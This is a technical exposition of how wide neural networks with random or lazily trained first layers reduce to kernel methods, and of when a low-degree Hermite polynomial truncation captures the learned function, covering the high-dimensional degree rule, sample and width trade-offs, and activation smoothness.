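# Kernel and random-feature approximation of neural networks: when a low-degree polynomial captures the learned function

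## Random first layers, kernels and polynomial truncation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. A kernel method, an older way to learn from examples, predicts the value at a new input by adding up contributions from the training inputs, each in proportion to a similarity score called the kernel. A very wide network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights is a kernel method, and theorists can work out what it learns. When the inputs have many dimensions, the learned function is often close to a low-degree polynomial in the input coordinates, so a short formula can replace thousands of neurons. The accuracy of this formula depends on the input dimension, the smoothness of the nonlinearity, the spread of the inputs, the function to be learned, any training of the first layer and the network's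 depth.

The simplest case has two layers. The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x).

Each of the N terms is a neuron. Its first-layer weights w_i are a vector of d numbers, and w_i·x is the projection of the input on that vector. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and a_i is the neuron's output weight. A common activation is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

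### Freezing the first layer

The fitting problem is hard to analyse because the first-layer weights sit inside σ. The random-feature model avoids this by drawing the vectors w_i at random, keeping them fixed, and fitting only the output weights a_i, which is linear regression on N random functions of the input. The idea goes back to work by Neal in 1996, and Rahimi and Recht developed it in 2008 as a randomised approximation to kernel methods (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020, *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*).

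In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) take inputs x of squared length d and draw each coordinate of w from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. The projection w·x then has variance 1 in every dimension, which keeps the formulas simple and the inputs to σ of order 1.

Suppose there are n training inputs x_1, …, x_n with labels y_1, …, y_n. Ridge regression picks the output weights that minimise the squared error on these labels plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. A little linear algebra turns the solution, which has N unknowns, into one with n unknowns:

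f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here y is the vector of labels, K_n is the n×n table of similarity scores between training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) lists the scores between the new input and each training input. With the output scaled by 1/√N, the score is

K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) [σ(w_1·x) σ(w_1·x′) + … + σ(w_N·x) σ(w_N·x′)],

which is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both inputs. The neurons enter the prediction only through this score. It is an average over N independent random draws, so as N grows the law of large numbers takes it to

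K(x, x′) = E_w[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

where E_w stands for the average over the random vector w. The infinitely wide random-feature model is therefore kernel ridge regression with the kernel K. As λ shrinks to zero, and provided K_n has an inverse, the fitted function passes through every training label.

Daniely, Frostig and Singer bound the rate of this convergence in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016). For ReLU networks, the width that guarantees an error of at most ε in the score of a given pair of inputs grows as 1/ε², so ten thousand neurons approximate each score to within roughly 0.01. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that this bound on individual scores doesn't determine how wide the network must be for its predictions to match those of the infinite network, because a prediction combines all n² scores through a matrix inverse.

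### Letting the first layer move a little

A gentler simplification lets the first-layer weights move, but keeps only the first-order effect of the movement. Let a_i⁰ and w_i⁰ be the starting values, f_0 the network at the start and σ′ the derivative of the activation. A first-order Taylor expansion in the weights gives

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ (a_i − a_i⁰) σ(w_i⁰·x) + Σ a_i⁰ ((w_i − w_i⁰)·x) σ′(w_i⁰·x).

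The first sum is a random-feature model with N trainable parameters, and the second is the tangent model, with Nd. The tangent model also becomes a kernel method at infinite width, with the kernel (x·x′/d) E_w[σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)]. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018, and many papers use that name for the sum of the two kernels.

A wide network can stay near this expansion during training because its weights don't need to move far to fit the labels. Suppose the output has a factor 1/√N and every neuron shifts its weights by about 1/√N. If the shifts pull in a common direction, the first-order changes in the output add up to order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. For a smooth activation, the second-order changes scale with the square of each shift and add up to only about 1/√N. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition under which weights that fit the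 data exactly exist close to the start, namely that the network's gradient changes slowly enough over the distance the linear fit requires. Under conditions of this type, the training error falls exponentially fast, and the trained network agrees with its linearised version at new inputs as well as at the training points. Gradient descent with small steps then ends at the exact fit nearest to the starting weights, which is kernel ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, caution that it was still unclear whether state-of-the-art networks train in this "lazy" regime, and a network whose weights travel further can behave quite differently.

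### Hermite polynomials and the best low-degree fit

Neither model is a polynomial yet. The route to one goes through the activation. Over a standard Gaussian variable z, the Hermite polynomials

He_0 = 1, He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1, He_3 = z³ − 3z, …

are mutually orthogonal: the average of He_j(z) He_k(z) is zero when j and k differ, and k! when they agree. Any activation with a finite mean square under the Gaussian has an expansion in them,

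σ(z) = Σ (μ_k/k!) He_k(z), with μ_k = E[σ(z) He_k(z)].

The μ_k are the Hermite coefficients of the activation σ. Because the Hermite polynomials are orthogonal, the mean square of the activation is a sum over degrees, E[σ(z)²] = Σ μ_k²/k!, where μ_k²/k! is the contribution from degree k.

Truncation keeps the terms up to some degree ℓ and drops the rest. To see that nothing of the same degree does better, take any competing polynomial g of degree at most ℓ and write it in the same form with coefficients g_k. Its mean squared error is

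E[(σ − g)²] = Σ_{k≤ℓ} (μ_k − g_k)²/k! + Σ_{k>ℓ} μ_k²/k!.

The second sum does not depend on g. The first is never negative and is zero exactly when g_k = μ_k, which gives the truncated expansion. A Taylor series instead matches a function near one point and needs derivatives there. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, but its Hermite expansion exists because the coefficients are averages.

The result carries over from the activation to the network. If the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians and w has length 1, then w·x is a standard Gaussian, and the truncated activation gives the best degree-ℓ approximation to the neuron. Polynomials that also depend on the other d − 1 directions do no better, because averaging them over those directions gives polynomials in w·x with no larger error. Best mean-square approximation is linear, so truncating every neuron of such a network gives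 the best degree-ℓ approximation to the network.

### The kernel as a power series

The same expansion gives the kernel, although the randomness now sits in a different place. Hold two inputs x and x′ fixed, both of squared length d, and let w vary. The projections u = w·x and v = w·x′ are two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation

ρ = x·x′/d,

the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The kernel is the average of σ(u)σ(v), so it requires the average of He_j(u) He_k(v).

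A generating function delivers that average in a few lines. The Hermite polynomials satisfy exp(tz − t²/2) = Σ t^k He_k(z)/k!. Multiply this series for u, in a variable s, by the series for v, in a variable t, and average. Because u and v are Gaussian with correlation ρ, the left side becomes exp(stρ) = Σ (stρ)^k/k!. The right side is a double sum over s^j t^k/(j! k!) times the average of He_j(u) He_k(v). Matching powers of s and t shows that the average is zero for j ≠ k and k! ρ^k for j = k. Substituting the expansion of σ twice, only the matched degrees survive:

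K(x, x′) = Σ (μ_k²/k!) ρ^k.

Daniely and colleagues state this as a lemma, and *Beyond ReLU* (2025) uses the same correspondence for a much wider family of activations. Each weight in the series equals the amount that degree contributes to the activation's mean square, so at ρ = 1 the series sums to the full mean square.

### The ReLU, degree by degree

For the ReLU, every number has a closed form, and the mean square is 1/2. The table gives each degree's share of the mean square, the running total, and the corresponding kernel term for two inputs with ρ = 0.1, as a fraction of K(x, x).

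| Degree k | μ_k | Share of mean square | Running total | Kernel term at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 31.8% | 31.83% | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 81.83% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.399 | 15.9% | 97.75% | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 97.75% | 0 |
| 4 | −0.399 | 1.3% | 99.07% | 0.0000013 |

Terms above degree 2 account for only 2.25% of the mean square. This share is small partly because the mean square includes the constant term, which any approximation can match. The quadratic approximation's error is 3.3% of the variance.

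The quadratic approximation to the ReLU is roughly 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z². It fits well where a Gaussian variable usually falls and poorly elsewhere. At z = 0 it gives 0.2 where the ReLU gives 0, at z = −1 it is slightly negative, and at z = 5 it gives 7.7 where the ReLU gives 5. The guarantee is for an average over Gaussian projections, so it doesn't hold for inputs that produce many large projections.

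The degree-3 coefficient is zero because max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, which makes the ReLU a linear function plus an even one, so every odd coefficient from degree 3 upwards vanishes. As a result, the odd part of the function fitted by a ReLU random-feature model without offsets is exactly linear, at any width and with any amount of data. Adding an offset inside the activation removes this restriction. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) uses neurons σ(w·x + b), where b is random with variance β², and reduces the variance of w·x to match. For inputs of squared length d, this replaces ρ in the series with β² + (1 − β²)ρ, so the original fourth-degree term now contains a multiple of ρ³.

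Training the first layer changes the relative weights of the degrees. The k-th Hermite coefficient of σ′ is μ_{k+1}, so the tangent kernel is the random-feature series with the weight at each degree k multiplied by k. This removes the constant term and gives more weight to higher degrees. For the ReLU, 18.2% of the tangent kernel's value at ρ = 1 lies above degree 2, against 2.25% for the random-feature kernel. The closed forms that Bietti and Mairal give for the two kernels agree with these figures. Truncating at degree 2 therefore loses little when the first layer is frozen but is considerably less accurate for the tangent model.

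### Why dimension matters

The dimension d enters through ρ. For two independent random inputs, spread evenly over all directions, ρ averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, so the inputs are nearly perpendicular when d is large. With d = 100, the typical size of ρ is 0.1, and the coefficient of a degree-3 term is multiplied by ρ³ = 0.001. With d = 2, the typical size is about 0.7 and its cube is about 0.35, so the higher-degree terms keep much of their weight.

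An input compared with itself has ρ = 1 in every dimension, and all powers of 1 are 1. The discarded terms therefore vanish from the table K_n almost everywhere except on its diagonal, where they survive in full. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that for n well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with inputs uniform on the sphere,

K_n ≈ (terms up to degree ℓ) + γI, where γ = Σ_{k>ℓ} μ_k²/k!.

For the ReLU truncated at degree 2, γ is about 0.011. The fitted predictor behaves like a ridge regression on low-degree polynomials with penalty λ + γ, which stays positive even when λ is zero.

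The number of samples matters because small entries can add up. A prediction combines n scores, and n terms of size d^(−k/2) with random signs add up to about √n · d^(−k/2). (For even k the terms also have a small positive average, which the lower degrees absorb.) The sum stays negligible only while n is well below d^k. This is the data-side reason for the degree rule, under which a random-feature model with N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) fits only the part of the target of degree at most ℓ. Width has to be counted separately. In the ReLU example at d = 100, using 10,000 neurons instead of infinitely many adds a random error to a score that is several thousand times larger than the degree-4 term for a typical pair.

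The diagonal also behaves differently from the other entries when the roles of inputs and neurons are swapped. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2026) estimates the average output of a given random network over Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it. At each layer, the method needs the covariance between two neurons after the activation. When the inputs to the activation are Gaussian, this is given by the same power series, now in the covariance before the activation. For two different neurons in a network of width N, the covariance before the activation is typically around 1/√N, so a truncated series is accurate and improves with width. For a neuron paired with itself, it is of order 1, and the truncation error does not shrink as the network gets wider. The method therefore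 truncates the series off the diagonal and, in the version that tracks means and covariances, computes the Gaussian variances exactly.

Real inputs are not spread evenly over all directions, so 1/√d is only a first guess for them. Hermite polynomials are still useful for such data. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) compares the eigenfunctions of rotation-invariant kernels with Hermite polynomials adapted to the covariance of the data. The eigenfunctions are the patterns that a kernel fits independently of one another. They closely matched the polynomials in four kernel-dataset pairings, which included real images, and the paper proves the match for Gaussian data in the limit of a wide kernel.

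### What gets truncated

The word "truncation" covers three operations that can give different answers.

Truncating the activation means replacing σ by its degree-ℓ polynomial and then fitting the output weights. At infinite width this produces exactly the truncated kernel, because each μ_k enters only one term of the series. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) uses this to approximate kernels with less computation, and its error bounds also cover the ReLU. At finite width the match is only approximate. Products of a kept-degree term and a dropped-degree term average to zero over all possible weights, but not over the N sampled weights, so truncating the activation also removes some of these cross terms.

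Truncating the kernel removes everything above degree ℓ, including the diagonal part γI, and this can change the fit qualitatively. A degree-2 kernel in 100 dimensions can only produce linear combinations of 5,151 monomials, so it cannot fit 10,000 noisy labels exactly, while the full ReLU kernel can. To approximate the full kernel, the truncated one needs γ added back as extra ridge.

After the full model is trained on the data, truncation replaces the learned function with its polynomial part up to degree ℓ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the fitted function, for n well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), as the low-degree part of the target plus a spiky remainder that makes it fit the training labels and contributes almost nothing elsewhere. Removing the remainder barely affects the error on new inputs, but the function no longer fits the training data exactly. For Gaussian inputs and first-layer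 weights of length 1, truncating each neuron's activation after training gives the same polynomial. If training has changed the lengths, each neuron's Hermite coefficients have to be recomputed for the new variance of its projection.

All three are expansions in the inputs. The tangent model is an expansion in the weights, and it and the polynomial approximation fail for unrelated reasons. Take a single ReLU neuron whose weight vector starts at w⁰ and turns to w, with length 1 throughout. To first order in the weights, its output is w·x wherever w⁰·x is positive and zero everywhere else. This function is linear in w, but no polynomial in x equals it. After a quarter turn, the tangent model is wrong on half of all Gaussian inputs, and its mean squared error equals the neuron's mean square, which is no better than predicting zero. The quadratic 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², where z = w·x for the new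 weights, has an error of only 2.25% of the mean square. The opposite can happen in a very wide network with two-dimensional inputs. Its weights may hardly move, which keeps the tangent model accurate, while the function it learns can have sharp features that no low-degree polynomial fits.

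## Quadratic and cubic targets in high dimension

In high dimension, a random-feature model can fail to learn anything about even a simple nonlinear function such as a sum of squares. Ghorbani and colleagues showed this in simulations with inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. They then proved the degree rule, which explains the failure and predicts how many neurons or samples are needed to avoid it.

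### The simulations

They drew inputs uniformly from the sphere of radius √d and first-layer weights uniformly from the sphere of radius 1. The activation was a shifted ReLU, max(u − 0.5, 0). One target was quadratic,

f(x) = (x_1² + … + x_{d/2}²) − (x_{d/2+1}² + … + x_d²),

and the other was cubic,

f(x) = (x_1³ − 3x_1) + … + (x_d³ − 3x_d).

They used labels without noise and fitted each model to n samples by least squares, taking the solution with the smallest weights when there were more weights than samples. They measured the squared error on 1,500 new inputs and divided it by the error of a constant prediction, so a relative error of 1 means the model predicts no better than a constant.

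On the quadratic target, the random-feature model's relative error stayed close to 1 at d = 20, 30, 50 and 100, even with many samples. It dipped slightly below 1 in the smaller dimensions, but this effect disappears once d reaches about 100. The tangent model, tested at d = 30 and 50, learned the quadratic, and its error fell towards zero as n grew. On the cubic target, it did no better than a constant predictor. Both models' errors peaked sharply where the number of samples matched the number of trainable weights, which is N for the random-feature model and Nd for the tangent model.

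With 240 neurons at d = 30 and 400 at d = 50, ridge regression lowered the error peak for both models but did not change the error at large n. This suggests that the models are limited by the functions they can represent, and a control experiment supports this. Ghorbani and colleagues aligned each first-layer weight vector with a randomly chosen coordinate, gave it a random Gaussian length, froze it, and fitted only the output weights. The error on the cubic then dropped far below the baseline. Both targets are sums of d one-variable functions, so a number of neurons proportional to d is enough if the neurons point along the coordinates, but choosing those directions requires knowing the target in advance.

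### Counting polynomials

Random directions fail because the space of polynomials is so large. In 100 variables there are 5,151 monomials up to degree 2: one constant, 100 linear terms, and 5,050 squares and products. Up to degree 3 there are 176,851. In d variables, the number up to degree ℓ grows like d^ℓ/ℓ!.

On the sphere a few of these monomials are redundant, because the squared coordinates always add up to d. Let B(d, k) be the number of linearly independent polynomials of degree k that are orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. At d = 100 its values are as follows.

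| Degree k | Monomials up to degree k | B(100, k) | Tangent-model neurons with B(100, k) weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 5,049 | 51 |
| 3 | 176,851 | 171,600 | 1,716 |

A random-feature model with N neurons can only produce combinations of N fixed functions. Split each of these functions into its parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whatever output weights the fit chooses, the degree-2 part of the result is a combination of the N degree-2 parts of the neurons. It therefore lies in a space of at most N dimensions, inside the B(d, 2)-dimensional space of all quadratics. The weight vectors point in random directions, so this smaller space has a random orientation relative to the target. On average, a random N-dimensional subspace of a B-dimensional space captures a share N/B of the squared length of a fixed vector. (Rotating the inputs doesn't produce every possible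 orientation of the subspace, but polynomials of a single degree are symmetric enough for the average to come out the same.)

The model can therefore explain at most a fraction N/B(d, 2) of a purely quadratic target, averaged over the random weights. This limit holds for any activation and any number of samples. With eight neurons per input dimension, as in the ridge experiments, it is 52% at d = 30, 31% at d = 50 and 16% at d = 100. The simulated models explained far less. A combination of neurons that reproduces some of the quadratic also contains parts of degree 3 and higher, which add error.

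For the tangent model, the same argument applies with Nd in place of N, since each neuron contributes d adjustable weights. With 800 neurons in 100 dimensions, the model has 80,000 weights, far more than the 5,049 dimensions of the quadratics but fewer than half the 171,600 of the cubics. At d = 30 and N = 240, the model has 7,200 weights and the cubics have only 4,930 dimensions, so counting alone does not rule out a good fit, but the simulated model did not learn the cubic. A good fit requires at least B(d, k) weights, but it may require far more before the higher-degree parts stop interfering.

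### The degree rule

The theorems make this precise as d grows. Write f_{>ℓ} for the part of the target above degree ℓ, and let the error be the lowest mean squared error that any choice of trainable weights achieves, as if samples were unlimited. Suppose that N is much larger than d^ℓ and at most d^(ℓ+1−δ), for some fixed δ > 0. Then, with probability approaching 1,

error of the random-feature model = E[f_{>ℓ}²] + a vanishing fraction of E[f²].

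This is the error of the best polynomial of degree ℓ. For the tangent model with N in the same range, the error is that of the best polynomial of degree ℓ + 1. In the simulations N was between d and d², so ℓ = 1, and the theorems predict a linear fit from random features and a quadratic fit from the tangent model.

The result holds for each fixed target, whereas classical approximation theory usually bounds the error on the hardest function in a smoothness class, with constants that depend on d in unspecified ways. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such bounds imply little at sizes like d = 100 and N = 1,000,000, where the degree rule gives a definite answer.

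When plotted against log p / log d, where p is the number of trainable weights, the error stays flat between whole numbers and drops near each one, as the model fits the next degree. Both models follow the same curve, with p = N for random features and p = Nd for the tangent model. At d = 100, for example, 20,000 weights correspond to 20,000 random-feature neurons or 200 tangent-model neurons, and either model fits the target up to degree 2. Polynomial regression on an incomplete list of monomials behaves similarly on typical targets, so neither neural model fits them better than a list of monomials with the same number of weights.

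The tangent model requires much less computation to evaluate. Each random-feature neuron requires d multiplications to compute a projection for one trainable weight, or about two million multiplications per prediction in this example. The tangent model shares each projection among d weights and requires about 40,000.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the exact solution of the least-squares problem. Let V_i be the average over inputs of f(x)σ(w_i·x), which measures how well neuron i matches the target, and let U_ij be the average of σ(w_i·x)σ(w_j·x), the overlap between two neurons. For output weights a, the mean squared error is

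E[f²] − 2aᵀV + aᵀUa.

The minimum is at a = U⁻¹V and equals E[f²] − VᵀU⁻¹V, so VᵀU⁻¹V is the explained part of E[f²]. The task is to show that f_{>ℓ} adds almost nothing to this part.

Let s_k be the part of the activation's mean square that lies at degree k on the sphere. It tends to μ_k²/k! as d grows. The degree-k part of a neuron points in a random direction in a space of B(d, k) dimensions, so its squared overlap with the degree-k part f_k of the target averages s_k E[f_k²]/B(d, k). Adding up N neurons and all degrees above ℓ gives

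average of |V_{>ℓ}|² ≤ N · max_{k>ℓ} [s_k/B(d, k)] · E[f_{>ℓ}²],

where V_{>ℓ} holds the overlaps of the neurons with f_{>ℓ}.

The neurons must also be distinct enough that small overlaps cannot combine into a large explained part. The matrix U is a sum of one matrix per degree. The degree-k matrix has s_k on its diagonal, and its other entries are smaller by a factor of about √B(d, k). The laborious step is to show that, for N up to d^(ℓ+1−δ), the degree-k matrix is close to s_k times the identity for every k > ℓ. Ghorbani and colleagues do this by bounding the largest eigenvalue of the off-diagonal part through the average trace of a high power of it. The trace is a sum over closed walks from neuron to neuron, and they simplify each walk by repeatedly averaging out neurons that it visits only once.

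The matrices of degree ℓ and below can only increase the eigenvalues of U, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least about Σ_{k>ℓ} s_k. Dividing the overlap bound by this sum limits the explained share of f_{>ℓ} to about

N · max_{k>ℓ} [s_k/B(d, k)] / Σ_{k>ℓ} s_k ≤ N/B(d, ℓ+1).

The bound no longer depends on the activation, and it goes to zero because B(d, ℓ+1) grows like d^(ℓ+1). The counting argument gives the same ratio with less work, but this proof also shows that the errors on the low-degree and high-degree parts of the target add, even at widths too small for the model to fit the low-degree part fully.

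### The same rule for samples

In the infinitely wide model the prediction is a weighted sum over training inputs,

f̂(x) = a_1 K(x, x_1) + … + a_n K(x, x_n),

and on the sphere K depends only on x·x_i. This has the form of a random-feature model with n neurons, in which the training inputs are the weight vectors and the kernel is the activation. Ghorbani and colleagues make this substitution and get the limit on kernels at once: with at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) samples, no choice of the a_i beats the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression reaches that error once n is well above d^ℓ log d.

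The limit covers any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian starting weights. Adding layers therefore doesn't let a network trained in the tangent-kernel regime learn x_1³ − 3x_1 from fewer than roughly d³ samples, which is a million at d = 100. The tangent model also loses its one-degree advantage at infinite width, where only the number of samples n matters.

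Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, describe the fit as shrinkage. Kernel ridge regression multiplies each component of the target by a factor between 0 and 1. On the sphere, when n is well between two powers of d, the factor for a degree-k component is approximately

n μ_k² d^(−k) / (n μ_k² d^(−k) + λ + γ),

where λ is the ridge penalty and γ is the contribution of the discarded terms on the kernel's diagonal. Take the ordinary ReLU with d = 100, n = 100,000 and no penalty, so that γ is about 0.011. The factor is 0.9999 for linear components, 0.993 for quadratic ones and 0.014 for degree 4. Each extra degree costs a factor of d, which makes the cut-off sharp in high dimension.

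The optimal error holds for every penalty λ from just above zero up to a limit that stays of order 1 as d grows. The training error is at most about (λ/(λ + γ))² times the mean square of the labels. In the ReLU example, a penalty of 0.001 leaves a training error below 1% of that mean square. The fitted function then fits the training labels almost exactly, including any noise, and still predicts new inputs as well as the best polynomial of the permitted degree.

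### Which activations qualify

The theorem's upper limit on what random features can fit requires only that the activation have a finite mean square over the projections, so it holds for a ReLU, a step function or a smooth curve. For the tangent model, Ghorbani and colleagues also assume that the activation's derivative does not grow too fast and that its Hermite coefficients satisfy a mild condition.

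The model is guaranteed to learn degrees 0 to ℓ only if the Hermite coefficients μ_0, …, μ_ℓ are all nonzero. A polynomial activation of degree 2 cannot learn degree 3, since a sum of quadratics is a quadratic. The hyperbolic tangent without offsets is odd, so all its even coefficients are zero, and no number of neurons will learn the quadratic target in the simulations.

The unshifted ReLU has no odd-degree components from degree 3 upwards, so its random-feature and tangent models can never learn the cubic target. The simulations used a shift for this reason. Ghorbani and colleagues mistakenly remark that the even coefficients vanish. In their own formula, the ReLU's derivative has nonzero coefficients at odd degrees, and these are the ReLU's coefficients one degree higher, at even degrees. Mei and colleagues state the condition correctly.

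For a ReLU with shift c, max(u − c, 0), the coefficient at degree k ≥ 2 is He_{k−2}(c) times the Gaussian density at c. This coefficient is zero only when c is a root of the Hermite polynomial He_{k−2}. For example, a shift of 1 removes the degree-4 part. The shift of 0.5 used in the simulations removes no low-degree part, but the degree-3 part is small, at about 2.5% of the activation's mean square.

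### Finite width and finite samples together

Ghorbani and colleagues studied unlimited samples and unlimited width separately. They conjectured that when both are finite, the smaller of the width N and the sample size n determines the degree up to which the model can fit the target. Mei and colleagues proved this, including for fits with no penalty. If the smaller is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and N and n differ by a factor of at least a small power of d, the model fits the target up to degree ℓ.

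They illustrated the result with a shifted ReLU at d = 50 and a degree-4 polynomial of a single projection of the input. The polynomial had 40% of its mean square at degree 1, 40% at degree 2, and 10% each at degrees 3 and 4. The theorem predicts these plateaus as d grows:

| Smaller of N and n | Degrees fitted | Error as a share of the target's mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 2,500 | up to 1 | 0.6 |
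| 2,500 to 125,000 | up to 2 | 0.2 |
| 125,000 to 6.25 million | up to 3 | 0.1 |
| above 6.25 million | up to 4 | 0 |

In the simulation, the error depended almost symmetrically on N and n, and it was still clearly above zero when both were near d³. Adding neurons beyond n reduced the error little, since a width of n raised to a power slightly above 1 was already close to optimal. However, the error rose to a high peak along the line N ≈ n.

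Rudi and Rosasco showed in 2017 that far smaller networks, with about √n log n random features, reach a test error of order 1/√n when the dimension and kernel are fixed and the target has a bounded norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates. When d is large and the target is arbitrary, using so few features increases the test error. With n slightly above d⁴ samples, a kernel fits polynomials up to degree 4, while √n neurons, slightly above d², fit only up to degree 2.

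Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, computed the test error exactly when the number of neurons N, the number of samples n and the input dimension d grow in fixed proportion. In this regime the model can learn at most a linear function. The test error peaks at N = n even with noiseless labels and a linear target, so label noise cannot be the whole cause. An optimally chosen penalty removes the peak. When the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, networks with many more neurons than samples and a vanishing penalty have the lowest error.

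### Sample sizes near a power of d

The degree rule does not cover the steps of the staircase, where n is comparable to d^ℓ. Hu and Lu (2022), in *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, derived the exact error there and found that it need not fall steadily as n grows.

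At such a step, kernel ridge regression fits everything below degree ℓ, nothing above it, and some of degree ℓ itself. Misiakiewicz gives the error, for inputs on the sphere or with coordinates ±1, as

E[f_ℓ²] · b + (E[f_{>ℓ}²] + noise variance) · v + E[f_{>ℓ}²].

The factors b and v depend on ψ and ζ. The ratio ψ = n/B(d, ℓ) is the number of samples per independent polynomial of degree ℓ. The ratio ζ = (γ + λ)/(μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) compares the penalty, including the part from the discarded terms, with the kernel's weight at degree ℓ. As n grows, b falls steadily, but v rises to a peak at ψ = 1, which is higher when ζ is smaller.

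At d = 100, the peak for the quadratic step is at about 5,049 samples. For the ordinary ReLU with no penalty, ζ is about 0.36 at the linear step and 0.14 at the quadratic step, so the quadratic step is more prone to a bump in the error. A large degree-ℓ part of the target prevents the bump, because the fall in b then outweighs the rise in v. The unlearned part f_{>ℓ} acts as extra noise in the formula, so the bump can occur even with noiseless labels. A bump can occur at every step, so the error can rise and fall several times as n grows, as earlier simulations had shown.

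The formula holds for a typical target drawn at random from a broad class. Extending it to every fixed target needs finer control of the kernel matrix, which Misiakiewicz left as an open problem for degree 2 and above.

### Other input distributions

The proofs use the symmetry of the sphere, which Mei and colleagues replaced with more general conditions. The kernel's leading eigenfunctions must not concentrate on a few unusual inputs, the discarded part of the kernel must have nearly the same diagonal value for all inputs, and the eigenvalues must have a gap at the cut-off. Inputs drawn uniformly from the vectors with ±1 coordinates meet these conditions under one further requirement that excludes very rapidly oscillating activations, and the same degree rule applies to them.

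Gaussian inputs closely resemble inputs on the sphere, but their lengths vary, which complicates the analysis. El Karoui showed in 2010 that, for a broad family of distributions, a kernel matrix is nearly linear when n is proportional to d. For n = d^q with larger q, the general result guaranteed only that the matrix is close to a polynomial one of degree ⌊2q⌋ (2q rounded down). At q = 3 this allows degree 6, twice the degree expected from the degree rule.

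*A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar, 2025) reduced the cut-off to ⌊4q/3⌋ for Gaussian inputs, including those whose variance differs by direction, with the effective dimension in place of d. At q = 3 this gives degree 4. The proof makes the columns of the kernel matrix independent instead of counting walks, so standard bounds for sums of independent random matrices apply. The same technique gives a short proof of the matrix approximation behind the degree rule on the sphere. For targets that depend on a few projections, the paper shows that kernel ridge regression cannot do better than the best polynomial of degree ⌊4q/3⌋.

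The conjectured cut-off is ⌊q⌋, but whether an approximation reaches it depends on the choice of polynomials. Kaushik and colleagues prove that an approximation built from Hermite polynomials of the inner product x·x′ cannot have a cut-off below ⌊4q/3⌋, even when the Gaussian inputs vary equally in all directions. For these inputs, the cut-off becomes ⌊q⌋ if each input is split into its length and its direction, because the directions are uniform on the sphere. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, their directions are not uniform, and the right family of polynomials is still unknown. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) works toward exact error formulas for kernel ridge regression on inputs whose spread across directions follows a power law.

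## Few input dimensions and activations with kinks

The degree rule assumes many input dimensions. With few dimensions, there are few low-degree polynomials to fit, so a model with enough samples and neurons soon fits higher degrees too. Up to degree 6, there are 1.7 billion monomials in 100 variables but only 28 in two. The high-degree terms of the kernel also shrink more slowly with degree. For two random points on a sphere, the average of ρ¹⁰ is about 0.00000008 in 100 dimensions and 0.25 on a circle. With few dimensions, the error of a truncated expansion therefore depends mainly on how quickly its coefficients fall, which depends on the smoothness of the activation.

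### How fast the Hermite coefficients fall

Consider first the step function, which is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. It is the derivative of the ReLU, so it also governs the tangent model of a ReLU network. Integration by parts turns μ_k into the average of the activation's k-th derivative. The first derivative of the step function is a spike at zero, and the other k − 1 derivatives act on the Gaussian density and produce a Hermite polynomial:

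|μ_k| = |He_{k−1}(0)| / √(2π).

This is zero for even k ≥ 2. For odd k = 2m + 1, |He_{2m}(0)| equals (2m)!/(2^m m!), which gives

μ_k²/k! = p_m/(2πk), where p_m = (2m)!/(4^m (m!)²).

The number p_m is the probability of exactly m heads in 2m fair coin tosses, about 1/√(πm). Substituting m ≈ k/2 gives μ_k²/k! ≈ 0.127 k^(−3/2). *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) contains the same series and contrasts its slow decay with the fast decay for the derivative of tanh.

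The ReLU's coefficient at degree k is the step function's coefficient at degree k − 1. Its contribution to the mean square is therefore the step function's contribution at degree k − 1 divided by k, which is about 0.127 k^(−5/2) at even k. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) gives a rate of k^(−5/4) for μ_k/√(k!), the square root of this rate. Each further order of smoothness divides the contribution by another factor of k, so an activation whose s-th derivative jumps has contributions that fall as k^(−s−3/2).

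The hyperbolic tangent has no jump in any derivative. Its decay depends on where it becomes infinite in the complex plane, and the nearest such points are ±iπ/2. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) uses a 1984 theorem by Boyd for functions of this kind. Applied to tanh, it gives

μ_k²/k! ≈ constant · k^(−1/2) · exp(−π√(k + 1/2)) for odd k,

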